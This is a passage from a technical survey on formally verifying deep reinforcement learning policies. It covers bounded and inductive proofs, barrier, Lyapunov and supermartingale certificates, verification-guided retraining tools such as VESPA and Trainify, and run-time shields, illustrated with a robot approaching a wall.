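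This method requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy without memory. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* handles continuous states by grouping them into boxes. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, splits each box until the policy chooses the same action throughout each piece, then computes a new box for every possible outcome of that action. This produces a Markov decision process in which an adversary picks the worst piece of each box. The highest failure probability from the starting box in this process is an upper bound on the true failure probability from every state in that box. If the bound is too high to be useful, MOSAIC splits the starting box and tries again.

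Bacci and Parker tested this on CartPole and a pendulum that the policy must keep upright. In both, each action had a 20% chance of executing twice, to imitate a faulty motor. For part of the pendulum's starting range, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, so the policy is safe there whether or not the fault occurs. But these results cover only seven steps, whereas training episodes could last 1,000.

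### State explosion

The number of states limits both methods. Avoidance has 15,625 (25³) states, which corresponds to three objects that can each occupy any of 25 cells. A third obstacle would multiply the number by 25, to 390,625. Every additional object or variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as *state explosion*.

In Bacci and Parker's method, the number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each box splits into two and each action has two outcomes. One box then leads to four after one step and to 4⁷ = 16,384 after seven. In practice, verifying the pendulum for seven steps required about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took about 50 minutes. CartPole required about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

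Using boxes still requires far fewer states than listing individual points. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) compared MOSAIC with enumerating every state to three decimal places, and the enumeration took more than five hours beyond six steps.

The growth slows down if different runs reach the same state, because the verifier then analyses that state only once. The robot with random drift is an extreme case. Starting at 1 metre, it can only ever be at 1, 0.1, 0 or −0.1 metres, so four states are enough for any number of steps. Boxes seldom coincide exactly, but a new box may lie entirely inside an earlier one, and Bacci's later method for random policies then merges the two. This is sound because the larger box already covers every state in the smaller one, although the bound on the risk may be looser.

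## Proving safety without a time limit

Suppose a robot starts 50 centimetres from a wall and moves 1 centimetre closer at every step. After 50 steps it touches the wall, which the safety property d ≥ 0 still allows, but step 51 violates the property. A reachable-set proof for 50 steps would be correct, but it covers only the sets the verifier has computed, so it misses the collision. Computing 100 steps would expose this fault, but a slower robot would need more steps, and over-approximation errors can grow as steps are added.

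Induction removes the time limit by checking a single step. Suppose a set S contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and a step from any state in S, under any disturbance, ends in S. The system is then in S after one step, after two, and so on forever, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A set that the system never leaves once inside is called an *invariant set*. The verifier has to check the step from every state in S, including states that no real run visits.

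### Invariant sets

The robot's corrected policy commands a move of min(d, 1) − 0.1. From any distance between 0 and 1 metre, the next distance is 0.1 + w, which lies between 0 and 0.2. A robot that starts in [0, 0.2] therefore stays there and is safe forever. From beyond 1 metre, the robot gets at most 1 metre closer per step (0.9 commanded plus 0.1 of drift), so it cannot pass the wall. The range d ≥ 0, which covers every start in front of the wall, is therefore also invariant.

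For most machines, the set of safe states is not invariant. A car 1 metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres per hour has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The engineer needs a smaller invariant set that excludes such states but still contains every starting state. Amir and colleagues note that finding useful invariants is undecidable in general, so no program can do it for every system.

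A bounded verifier sometimes proves safety without a time limit. If a new reachable set lies inside an earlier one, all later sets lie inside sets the verifier has already checked, so it can stop. This happens with the corrected robot as soon as its reachable set shrinks.

### k-induction and whiRL 2.0

A property can hold on every real run and still fail the one-step check. Suppose the robot's software contains a leftover test routine with two countdown states. State "two" leads to state "one", and "one" makes the robot drive into the wall at full speed. The robot starts in normal operation and never enters the routine, but the check covers every safe state, including "one", so it fails on the step from "one" to the collision.

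*k-induction* uses longer sequences of states. The verifier searches for k safe states in a row followed by an unsafe one, starting from any state. It also checks that the first k states of every real run are safe. If the search finds no such sequence and the check passes, the property holds forever, because the first unsafe state of any run would have to follow k safe ones. In the example, the search still finds a sequence for k = 2, consisting of "two", "one" and the collision. It finds none for k = 3, since no state leads to "two", and this proves the property. If "two" could also lead to itself, no value of k would be enough, and the engineer would have to supply the invariant "the robot is in normal operation".

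The tool whiRL 2.0, which Amir and colleagues built on the verifier Marabou, alternates between searching for a violation from the starting states and attempting a proof by k-induction. It raises k until it finds a violation, completes a proof, or runs out of time. Each increase adds another copy of the network to the query, which can make the running time grow exponentially. For Aurora, the congestion controller, the tool limits this growth by requiring consecutive inputs to agree on the nine rate changes they share.

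Amir and colleagues also used the method for liveness properties. The verifier searches for k states in a row in which the desired event does not happen. If there are none, the event happens at least once in every k steps. They proved within seconds that, when network conditions are excellent, Aurora never goes two steps in a row without raising its rate. The proof that, on a lossy link, it never goes five steps in a row without lowering its rate took about 4.5 hours. An earlier check had found that Aurora can fail to lower its rate once, which is compatible with this result.

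The Aurora results warrant caution because *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) attributes an error in the whiRL work on Aurora to a wrongly encoded property, and reports that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. A proof does not show whether the property was encoded correctly.

whiRL 2.0 needed only one step of induction and about 20 minutes to prove that Pensieve, the video streamer, lowers the resolution on a poor connection before the download finishes. The proof assumes that every four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, and covers only download times in steps of 0.1 seconds.

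A proof about a single decision also has no time limit if it covers every input the policy can receive. Amir and colleagues constructed one for DeepRM, the job scheduler, by letting the inputs that describe the cluster's load take any value. They showed that whenever identical jobs fill the queue, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, even if the cluster is full. The bad decisions that earlier checks had found on a full cluster were therefore its normal behaviour.

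### Barrier functions

In a system with many variables, an invariant set can have a complicated shape. A *barrier function* h describes the set by a formula, as all the states where h is at least 0. It is one kind of *certificate*, a function whose values prove that the system cannot reach an unsafe state. For a policy that acts in steps, the conditions are:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
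3. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ (1 − g)·h(x) for every possible next state x′, where g is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

Under the third condition, h can shrink by at most a fraction g per step, so it never becomes negative and the system never enters an unsafe state.

The obvious choice for the robot is h(d) = d. The worst drift takes it to d − u − 0.1, so the third condition becomes d − u − 0.1 ≥ (1 − g)·d, or

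u ≤ g·d − 0.1.

At 1 metre, this allows a command of 0.9 metres for g = 1 and 0.4 metres for g = 0.5. The robot may use up its whole margin in one step with g = 1, but with g = 0.5 it keeps at least half its remaining distance in each step, so it approaches the wall more gently.

The corrected policy satisfies the condition for g = 1, which proves it safe. It violates the condition for g = 0.5 at every distance between 0 and 2 metres, although it is still safe. A failed check can therefore mean that the policy is dangerous, or only that the engineer chose h or g badly.

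A *control barrier function* only requires that at least one permitted action in each state satisfies the third condition. The robot can always back away, but if it could back away only 5 centimetres per step, the worst drift would still leave it 5 centimetres closer after each step, and no barrier function would exist. A control barrier function proves that a safe action is available, but not that the policy chooses it, so engineers mostly use these functions to correct a policy's actions during operation.

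Much of the literature treats time as continuous, and the third condition then concerns the rate at which h changes. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checks this condition only where h = 0, because a continuous path cannot leave the set without crossing its edge. (The paper uses the opposite sign, with safe states at or below 0.) A controller that acts in steps can jump over the edge, as the robot does under its original policy, so a continuous-time certificate does not automatically cover a policy that acts ten times a second.

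### Lyapunov functions and reaching a goal

A robot that backs away forever would satisfy the barrier conditions, so proving progress towards a target requires another tool. A *Lyapunov function* V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the target is reached, like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) requires V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for a fixed κ above 0, where x is the current state and x′ is the next, so V shrinks at least exponentially fast.

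This also gives an invariant set, the states where V is below some level ρ. A system that starts in this set stays in it, provided that no step leaves the region in which the verifier checked the condition. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe forever.

Because of the drift, the robot can't settle at a single point, but it can reach a goal region. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, by Mandal, Amir and colleagues, proves this kind of property with a *reach-while-avoid* certificate. V must be at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, where α is larger than β. From every state outside the goal with V at most β, each step must lower V by at least ε. V must also have a lower bound, so that it can't fall forever. Together, these conditions guarantee that the system reaches the goal without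 passing through an unsafe state.

For the corrected robot, let the goal be [0, 0.2] and let starting distances extend to 10 metres. Set V to −1 in the goal, to 20 past the wall, and to d everywhere else, with β = 10, α = 20 and ε = 0.8. From beyond 1 metre, each step brings the robot between 0.8 and 1 metre closer, so V falls by at least 0.8. From anywhere between 0.2 and 1 metre, the next step ends in the goal, and V falls by more than 1. The robot therefore reaches the goal within 13 steps. These conditions do not restrict what happens after arrival, but the robot stays in the goal because [0, 0.2] is an invariant set.

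### Training a network to be the certificate

For a spacecraft or a quadrotor, nobody can simply guess the right function. Older methods could search for one automatically, but mostly among polynomials. Researchers now train a neural network to propose the certificate, in a loop with a verifier:

1. Train the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
2. Have the verifier search the whole region for a violating state.
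3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data, often with others nearby, and go back to training.
4. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

Some projects train a candidate certificate but never verify it. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that penalising violations at sampled states does not make a function a certificate, and it describes published multi-agent barrier functions that their designers never verified.

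The loop often has to change the policy too. No certificate could pass for the robot's original policy, but h(d) = d is valid for the corrected one.

Mandal and colleagues ran the loop on a version of the spacecraft docking problem, with a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance from the target. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables. With reinforcement learning alone, compliance with the speed limit was erratic. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, a policy with two layers of 16 units kept to the limit in 30% of runs, one with 32 units per layer in 5%, and one with 64 in 100%. Nearly all the networks docked reliably, but the faster ones still took at least 50 steps on average, too many to verify by copying the network once per step. The spacecraft often spiralled towards its target, which made it hard to find a property for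 ordinary induction.

The team trained a policy with two layers of 20 units together with a certificate with two layers of 30, using Marabou as the verifier. Standard reach-while-avoid certificates succeeded only once, for the smallest set of starting positions. Fixing V by hand in the goal and the unsafe region, as in the robot example, made training easier and produced certificates for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but none for 4 or 5 metres within 12 hours.

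The solution was to chain certificates. One policy brings the spacecraft from nearby to the target, and the next brings it from further out into the region that the first certificate covers. Five stages extended the range to 11 metres and took 5.7 hours of training and verification, counting only the fastest of five trials at each stage. The competition's unsolved docking problem starts the spacecraft much further out, and the speed limit at one start implies a distance of about 99 metres. The certificates require V to fall by only one ten-millionth per step, so they prove that the spacecraft will arrive but give no useful limit on how long that will take.

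Yang, Dai and colleagues call the verifier less often by running α,β-CROWN only after training. During training, they look for violations with a gradient search, which takes little compute but can miss some. They also check the Lyapunov condition only inside the set they want to certify, whereas earlier methods required it throughout a surrounding box. In their two-dimensional example, the new method certifies a whole square, while the old one certifies only the circle inside it, or 79% of the area. The change mattered in practice for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, where training under the old condition never eliminated the violations.

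| System | What the controller observes | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor | Six laser distance readings | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When a controller cannot observe the full state, a second network estimates it, and the proof has to include the estimation error. Yang and colleagues trained these controllers directly for stability, not by reinforcement learning. Neither their proofs nor those for the spacecraft allow for disturbances during the run. The team also found that an earlier tool's code had skipped parts of the region it was meant to check, so its proof for a six-variable aircraft model was incomplete.

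Other studies verify control barrier functions without involving a policy. Hu and colleagues divided the edge of the safe set into boxes and counted those in which they could prove the barrier condition. With ordinary training and the mildest version of the condition, they proved it in 70% of the boxes for a car with three state variables, 40% for a robot with four and 35% for a quadrotor with six. The best earlier method proved 62%, 38% and 31%. None of these results guarantees safety, because the system might leave the set through any unproved box. For the car, however, the team reached 100% by letting the verifier keep splitting the boxes.

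Smooth activation functions make the problem harder because they make the slope of the barrier function vary continuously. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to these slopes. Its method verified one network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the solver dReal. All six of the paper's networks passed, but the hardest took 36 minutes and required checking about 3 million regions. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds further.

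### Certificates for random disturbances

If a disturbance is random, a certificate can bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and whose value is a supermartingale as long as the system is safe. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is then at most V(x₀).

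We can see why by stopping each run when it first reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of V at any later time is still at most V(x₀). V is at least 1 in each failed run and at least 0 in the others, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed V(x₀).

Suppose the robot has switched off its motor, and at each step the drift moves it 0.1 metres away from the wall with probability 0.8 or 0.1 metres closer with probability 0.2. A worst-case proof is impossible because the robot could drift closer every time. Now take

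V(d) = 0.25^(10d + 1).

V equals 1 at d = −0.1, the first position past the wall. A step away from the wall divides V by 4, and a step closer multiplies it by 4. The expected next value is therefore 0.8 × V/4 + 0.2 × 4V = V, as required. If the robot starts at 0.2 metres, the probability that it ever hits the wall is at most 0.25³, or about 1.6%, however long it drifts.

No such certificate can give a useful bound for the robot's original policy under the random drift considered earlier, because a 1% risk at each step makes eventual failure certain. A weaker certificate, which allows the expected value of V to rise by up to c per step, still limits the probability of failure within n steps to at most V(x₀) + c·n. Setting V to 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones gives c = 0.01, so the bound for ten steps is 10%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%.

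The verifier now has to bound both the network and, at every state, an average over all possible disturbances. Vertovec and colleagues credit Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti with applying linear bound propagation to barrier functions for random systems in 2023.

### Does a certificate only move the work to a second network?

Marzari and colleagues object that methods based on learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The certificate is also a neural network, so verifying it has the same limits of scale, and the proof also needs a model of the environment.

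This is true, but the new problem involves only a single step. For the docking spacecraft, the check uses one copy of the policy, with 40 hidden units, and two copies of the certificate, with 60 each, to compare V before and after the step, for a total of 160 units. Following the policy for 50 steps would involve 2,000 units and would still not cover step 51. The engineer can also choose a small certificate that is easy to verify, whereas the task largely determines how large the policy must be. Nobody has to trust the certificate's training, because any function that passes the check is a valid proof.

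The drawback is that the check has to cover a whole region of states, which becomes harder with every added variable. The verification times for the quadrotor and the falling success rates reported by Hu and colleagues both show this. Yang and colleagues needed almost nine hours for a system with eight variables, and they describe the size of their systems as moderate. A policy that receives camera images has far too many variables for this check unless the engineer can describe the images with a few. Certificates are therefore most useful for small systems that run for a long time. For a short manoeuvre, a bounded proof may be easier.

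Some recent work reduces the computation the loop needs. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid by construction once training converges. Each training step computes the bounds that a verifier would compute, which removes the separate search for counterexamples. By contrast, the older tool FOSSIL often needs many rounds of training and verification, each with up to 1,000 passes through the data.

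An existing certificate can also reduce the computation needed to verify a system again after its conditions change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) first adjusts only the certificate's last layer and leaves the policy unchanged. The certificate's conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so this problem is comparatively easy. If it has no solution, the method adjusts the policy together with that layer. If that also fails, it retrains both networks for the affected region.

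## Training a policy until it passes verification

When a verifier finds a policy unsafe, the engineer can train a new one from scratch and verify it. This may take many attempts, because nothing in the training steers the new policy away from the old one's failures. *Counterexample-guided training* uses the failures the verifier finds to choose what the policy trains on next. The loops that train a certificate work similarly, but counterexample-guided training doesn't need a second network to prove the policy safe.

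### The repair loop

1. Train a policy in the usual way.
2. Verify it, and stop if the verifier proves the property.
3. Otherwise, extract the states in which the violation occurs.
4. Trace them back to earlier states in which a better action could still have prevented the violation.
5. Continue training from those earlier states, then return to step 2.

The robot at the wall shows why step 4 is necessary. Its original policy's violating states lie past the wall, and training from them would be pointless because the robot has already crashed. One step earlier, the robot was less than 1.1 metres from the wall, and a smaller command would have prevented the collision. If a machine cannot stop within one step, training has to start from states more than one step before the violation.

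Retraining can also change the policy's behaviour in states where it was already safe. Lowering the output bias by 0.1 makes the robot safe but reduces the command at long range from 1 metre to 0.9. Without drift, the robot then takes 11 steps instead of 10 to get from 10 metres to within 0.1 metres of the wall. The policy u = min(d − 0.1, 1) is just as safe and takes only 10 steps. Both policies pass verification, so the reward has to favour the faster one during training.

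### VESPA: repairing decision trees

König and colleagues built this loop into their tool, VESPA. Its policies are decision trees rather than neural networks. Each step in a decision tree compares one state variable with a threshold, and the result leads either to another comparison or to a *leaf*, which holds an action. For example, the robot's tree might have it back away by 0.1 metres if d is at most 1.1 and advance by 1 metre otherwise.

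Trees are convenient for set propagation because they split each set into pieces with a single action each, so the verifier never has to bound a network's output. For example, the verifier cuts the starting range of 0.5 to 1.5 metres at the threshold of 1.1. The nearer piece leads to distances from 0.5 to 1.3 metres and the farther piece to distances from 0 to 0.6, so the first step is safe. The number of pieces is the difficulty, because the trees in the study could have up to 128 leaves and every set can break into that many pieces at every step. VESPA reduces the number by discarding any piece that lies inside another with the same action, which does not affect the verdict.

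The tool can represent the pieces as boxes or zonotopes. Zonotopes follow linear motion more precisely, but a threshold splits a box exactly into two boxes, while splitting a zonotope generally produces shapes that are not zonotopes. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the tree often switches between actions, and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where the car's position and speed strongly affect each other.

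VESPA records the actions that led to each piece. When a piece leaves the safe region, the tool takes the violating part and applies the equations of motion in reverse, once for each recorded action. On CartPole it goes back ten steps, the best of the values the team tried (2, 6, 10 and 14). On MountainCarContinuous, where the car has 200 steps to reach the top of the hill, the decisive mistake could come at any point in a run, so the tool goes back to the start.

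Half of the new training episodes begin in the regions found this way, and the rest begin in the usual starting states to preserve the policy's learned behavior there. Every region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size, so a tiny region that ordinary training would almost never reach gets as much training as a large one. A round of retraining lasts 100,000 environment steps, compared with 50 million for the original training on CartPole. On CartPole, the new policy replaces the old one only if VESPA can verify it for at least as many steps.

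The team first checked whether a high return indicated safety. They selected six CartPole policies with near-maximal returns. VESPA could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27 steps. All six passed for ten steps, the horizon used in an earlier study of tree policies. A proof over a short horizon can therefore miss rare failures, as testing can.

To measure how much the counterexamples helped, König and colleagues also ran the loop with every episode starting from the usual initial states. This version still verified every candidate and rejected those that did worse.

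| | Before retraining | VESPA | Same loop without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| CartPole: runs in which the verifier ran out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs ending in a full proof | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

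The counterexamples clearly made the CartPole loop faster. After two rounds, VESPA had proved a mean of at least 85.1 steps, which the version without counterexamples needed ten rounds to match. But that version eventually achieved about three-quarters of VESPA's improvement, so much of the gain came from extra training and from rejecting worse candidates. The true difference may be larger, because VESPA's runs reached the memory limit more often, so their figures are more often underestimates. The evidence from MountainCarContinuous is weaker because the 60 runs started from only six distinct policies, and the version without counterexamples also succeeded in most of them.

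No CartPole policy was verified for all 200 steps. At CartPole's usual 50 decisions per second, 92.7 steps is less than two seconds of balancing, but it is about nine times as long as earlier proofs covered for tree policies on this task. The MountainCarContinuous proofs cover all 200 steps from every standard starting position, while related proofs covered only 15–30% of those positions.

### Changing the states, the reward or the loss

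A verifier's result can also change what the policy receives as input. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into cells and gives the neural network only the boundaries of the current cell, so the network has to choose the same action everywhere in that cell. To verify the policy, Trainify runs the network once for each cell it can reach, works out which cells could come next, and checks the property on the resulting finite graph. If a cell violates the property, Trainify splits it and continues training with the finer division.

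Trainify limits the number of new cells by splitting only along variables that appear in the property. In the team's example, a mountain car must eventually reach a certain position, so Trainify halves a cell's range of positions and leaves its range of speeds unchanged.

The network's size hardly affects this method because the verifier uses only the network's output for each cell. When Jin and colleagues enlarged the mountain-car network from 16 to 200 units per layer, the time to verify that the car reaches its goal rose from 27 to 29 seconds. For conventionally trained networks of the same sizes, the verifier Verisig 2.0 took 46 seconds on the smaller and just over an hour on the larger. Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property in the study, whereas Verisig verified eight and did not support six of the others. But the number of cells still limits the method, and each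 CartPole verification took about 54 minutes.

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, use the verifier to adjust the reward. Their tool, Reintrainer, measures how far a policy is from satisfying a property. For example, the earlier property limits the robot's commands to 0.8 metres when the robot is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the wall. By verifying a series of limits, the tool would find that the original policy satisfies a limit of 1 metre but nothing stricter, which leaves a gap of 0.2 metres. If the gap shrinks from round to round, the policy is improving, even if the verifier still returns "unsafe" each time.

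Reintrainer then penalises violations during training. The penalty grows as the violating state gets further from the edge of the region where the rule applies, and inputs that strongly affect the network's output count for more. If a violation develops over several steps, the tool also changes the rewards for the steps that led to it.

Reintrainer's policies satisfied the chosen properties on all six tasks, but ordinarily trained policies also satisfied them on three. Yang and colleagues also retrained policies with Trainify, and these failed on the other three tasks. These failures do not contradict Trainify's published proofs, which covered different properties for mountain-car and CartPole. Trainify reports success only after it has proved every property, so the failed runs presumably ended without a proof.

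A penalty can also be based on an estimate of how much of a region is unsafe. In much of safe reinforcement learning, the cost signal is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so an agent has to crash repeatedly to learn which states are dangerous. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) instead samples states from a risky region around the agent and runs the agent's network on them. The penalty is the share of sampled states in which the network chooses a forbidden action. With the 0.8-metre limit, the robot's original policy would get a penalty of about 0.7 whenever the robot was in the specified range, even if it had not hit anything. After an unsafe event that no existing rule covers, the method adds a new rule against repeating that action in nearby states.

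Marchesini and colleagues use sampling because exact verification is too slow to run throughout training. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee for this kind of estimate of the unsafe region's size, but does not guarantee that the final policy is safe.

Finally, the verifier's bounds can become part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) use the software behind α,β-CROWN to bound the states the system could reach after a given number of steps. If these bounds extend into the unsafe region, training adjusts the weights to move them out of it. The policy becomes easier to verify as it becomes safer. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*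 (2025) notes that when training uses counterexamples, it isn't obvious which points to sample, or how many. Training on the bounds avoids this difficulty.

Wu and colleagues start with a short horizon and gradually lengthen it. Training a policy to be safe at step 50 may make it unsafe at step 20, so the method keeps a list of starting regions that violated safety, or nearly did, at shorter horizons. It also computes the reachable sets in stages, each starting from the bounds of the last. For 20 steps of a lane-following task, this reduced the time for 20 passes of training from 186 seconds to 25 seconds.

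If some starting states still have no proof, the method trains extra policies for them. At the start of each run, the system selects the policy verified for its starting state. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, a single policy was provably safe for only 74.7% of the starting region, but several policies together covered all of it.

The final proofs of these methods cover very different things:

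| Method | What the final proof covers | What it assumes about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| VESPA | Staying safe, or reaching a goal, for up to 200 steps | Known deterministic equations |
| Trainify | Staying safe or reaching a goal, without a time limit on four of six tasks | Known deterministic equations |
| Reintrainer | Single decisions on three tasks; staying safe or reaching a goal on three | Nothing for single decisions; otherwise known deterministic behaviour |
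| Wu and colleagues | Staying safe for 15 to 80 steps | A neural network that approximates the real dynamics |
| Marchesini and colleagues | Single decisions only, in a separate check after training | Nothing |

Trainify's proof applies only if the deployed system also divides states into cells, because the network receives cells rather than exact states. Wu and colleagues' proofs cover the approximating network, so they apply to a real quadrotor only if the engineer bounds the difference between the network and the quadrotor and includes it as a disturbance.

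### The cost in reward

Wu and colleagues compared their policies with those of five other safe reinforcement learning methods. The table shows the longest horizon for which they could verify safety from every starting state, and the average reward. For the other methods, each figure is the best of the five.

| Task | Steps verified, other methods | Steps verified, Wu and colleagues | Reward, other methods | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
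|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a vehicle | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

On three of the tasks, the longer proofs came with almost no loss of reward or a slightly higher reward. On lane following, the reward was 44% lower. The other methods were already safe from at least 99.9% of sampled starting states on that task, so most of their behaviour was not dangerous. Some of the lost reward may come from the verifier's limits, since this training also discourages behaviour that is safe but hard to prove safe. In three dimensions, the policy with a reward of 145 failed from more than a tenth of the sampled starting states, so its reward is not a fair target.

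Trainify's policies achieved about the same return as conventionally trained ones. The largest drop was on a task called B2, where the return with the larger network fell from −24 to −27. Reintrainer's average rewards were at least as high as those of conventional training on every task, but the difference was larger than the variation between episodes on only one task, B1.

VESPA's return on CartPole is probably lower because its retraining episodes end at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps, so retraining gives the policy no practice at the later steps. The median return fell only to 492, so most of the fall in the mean comes from a few policies that deteriorated badly. Training over the full episode might avoid this loss, even if the proof covers only the first 200 steps.

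### Policies designed for verification

VESPA's trees learn directly from the reward, whereas VIPER first trains a neural network and then trains a decision tree to imitate it. The tree learns mainly from states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, who introduced VIPER in 2018, proved such trees correct for the first ten steps of CartPole.

König and colleagues later used VIPER to extract 21 CartPole trees, with leaf limits from 2 to 128. Only three had an average return of at least 490, and none was provably safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the 21, they found runs that failed within those 200 steps. A tree may be easy to verify, but copying a network into one doesn't make the policy safe and can reduce its reward.

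In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues searched not for a tree but for a short program that behaves like the network, together with an invariant set that proves the program safe. If the proof leaves out some starting states, the method searches for another program to cover them. The program can replace the network, or run beside it and take over whenever the network's action would lead out of the invariant set. Running both keeps more of the network's performance, but the safety proof then holds only while the program keeps running beside the network.

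*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) presents REVEL, a system that alternates during training between improving a neural policy and improving a simple verified policy that guards it. The guard also keeps exploration safe. It has to be simple enough to verify repeatedly, which can limit the neural policy's performance, though faster verification would allow more capable guards.

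Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) changed the network's design so that its action is a linear function of the state within each region of the state space. The robot's corrected policy already has this form, since it commands d − 0.1 up to 1 metre and 0.9 beyond. A verifier can analyse each formula separately without approximating a whole network. A piecewise-linear controller needs only one piece for the sloping part of this policy, while a tree with one fixed action per leaf would need many leaves to approximate it.

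### How the loop can fail

Retraining a policy to satisfy one property can leave it violating others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) reports this problem in a surgical robotics task. Policies trained on only some of the safety properties never violated those but violated others much more often. Training on all of them reduced the mean violation rate from 27% to 3.07%. An engineer should therefore verify every property again after each round, and keep old counterexamples in the training data after the policy has learned to handle them, so that it doesn't forget them.

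The training loop may never converge, because nothing guarantees that the next policy will be better or that a safe one exists. For example, if the drift could outpace the robot's retreat, no policy would be safe and the loop would produce counterexamples forever. Finding a control barrier function first would show that a safe policy exists.

Training can get stuck even if a safe policy exists. Wu and colleagues describe policies that are safe for k steps but end up close to an obstacle and moving towards it, so that no small change makes them safe at the next step. Their method reduces this risk by extending the horizon several steps at a time. When a round is unsuccessful, VESPA discards the new policy and retrains the old one with a different random seed.

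Training against a spurious counterexample, or false alarm, such as the collision that plain intervals produce for the corrected robot, could make the robot more hesitant without making it safer.

König and colleagues checked how often their verifier raised false alarms. On MountainCarContinuous, 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a run that missed the goal. False alarms were more common on CartPole. When they split the starting states behind a reported violation into 16 smaller boxes, the violation disappeared at that step in 16 of 21 cases. Retraining still worked, perhaps because states that nearly fail are also useful to train on.

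Trainify splits cells without checking whether the counterexamples found in them are real, which adds rounds of training and verification. When simulation takes little compute, it makes sense to run the policy from each reported region before retraining. If no run fails, verifying that region more precisely may be a better use of time than retraining.

A policy can change after verification without further training. For example, engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster on small processors. The corrected robot has no safety margin, so if this rounding raised its command by a millimetre, the worst drift would push it a millimetre into the wall. VESPA's proofs allow for rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but not for later changes to the policy. The last verification should therefore use the exact version that will run on the machine.

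## Deciding at run time whether an action is safe

Some policies keep failing verification however often engineers retrain them, and others are too large to verify. A shield can still make these policies safe to run, provided it also catches actions that are harmless now but make a later accident unavoidable.

### The safety function

Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the shield has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. It may be 1 only if every state s′ that the action could lead to meets two conditions:

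- s′ is safe.
- At least one action a′ in s′ has φ(s′, a′) = 1.

For the robot at the wall, the accepted commands are those with u ≤ d − 0.1, as before. The second condition does not rule out any of them, because the robot can always back away.

The safety proof is by induction. If the system starts in a safe state with at least one accepted action, and the shield lets only accepted actions through, the next state is safe and has an accepted action, whatever the disturbance. The same argument applies to every later state, so the system stays safe and always has an accepted action. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the policy is untrained or still learning. If an episode has a fixed length, its last state must be safe but doesn't need an accepted action.

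φ may be 0 for an action that is in fact safe. This can reduce performance, but the proof still holds.

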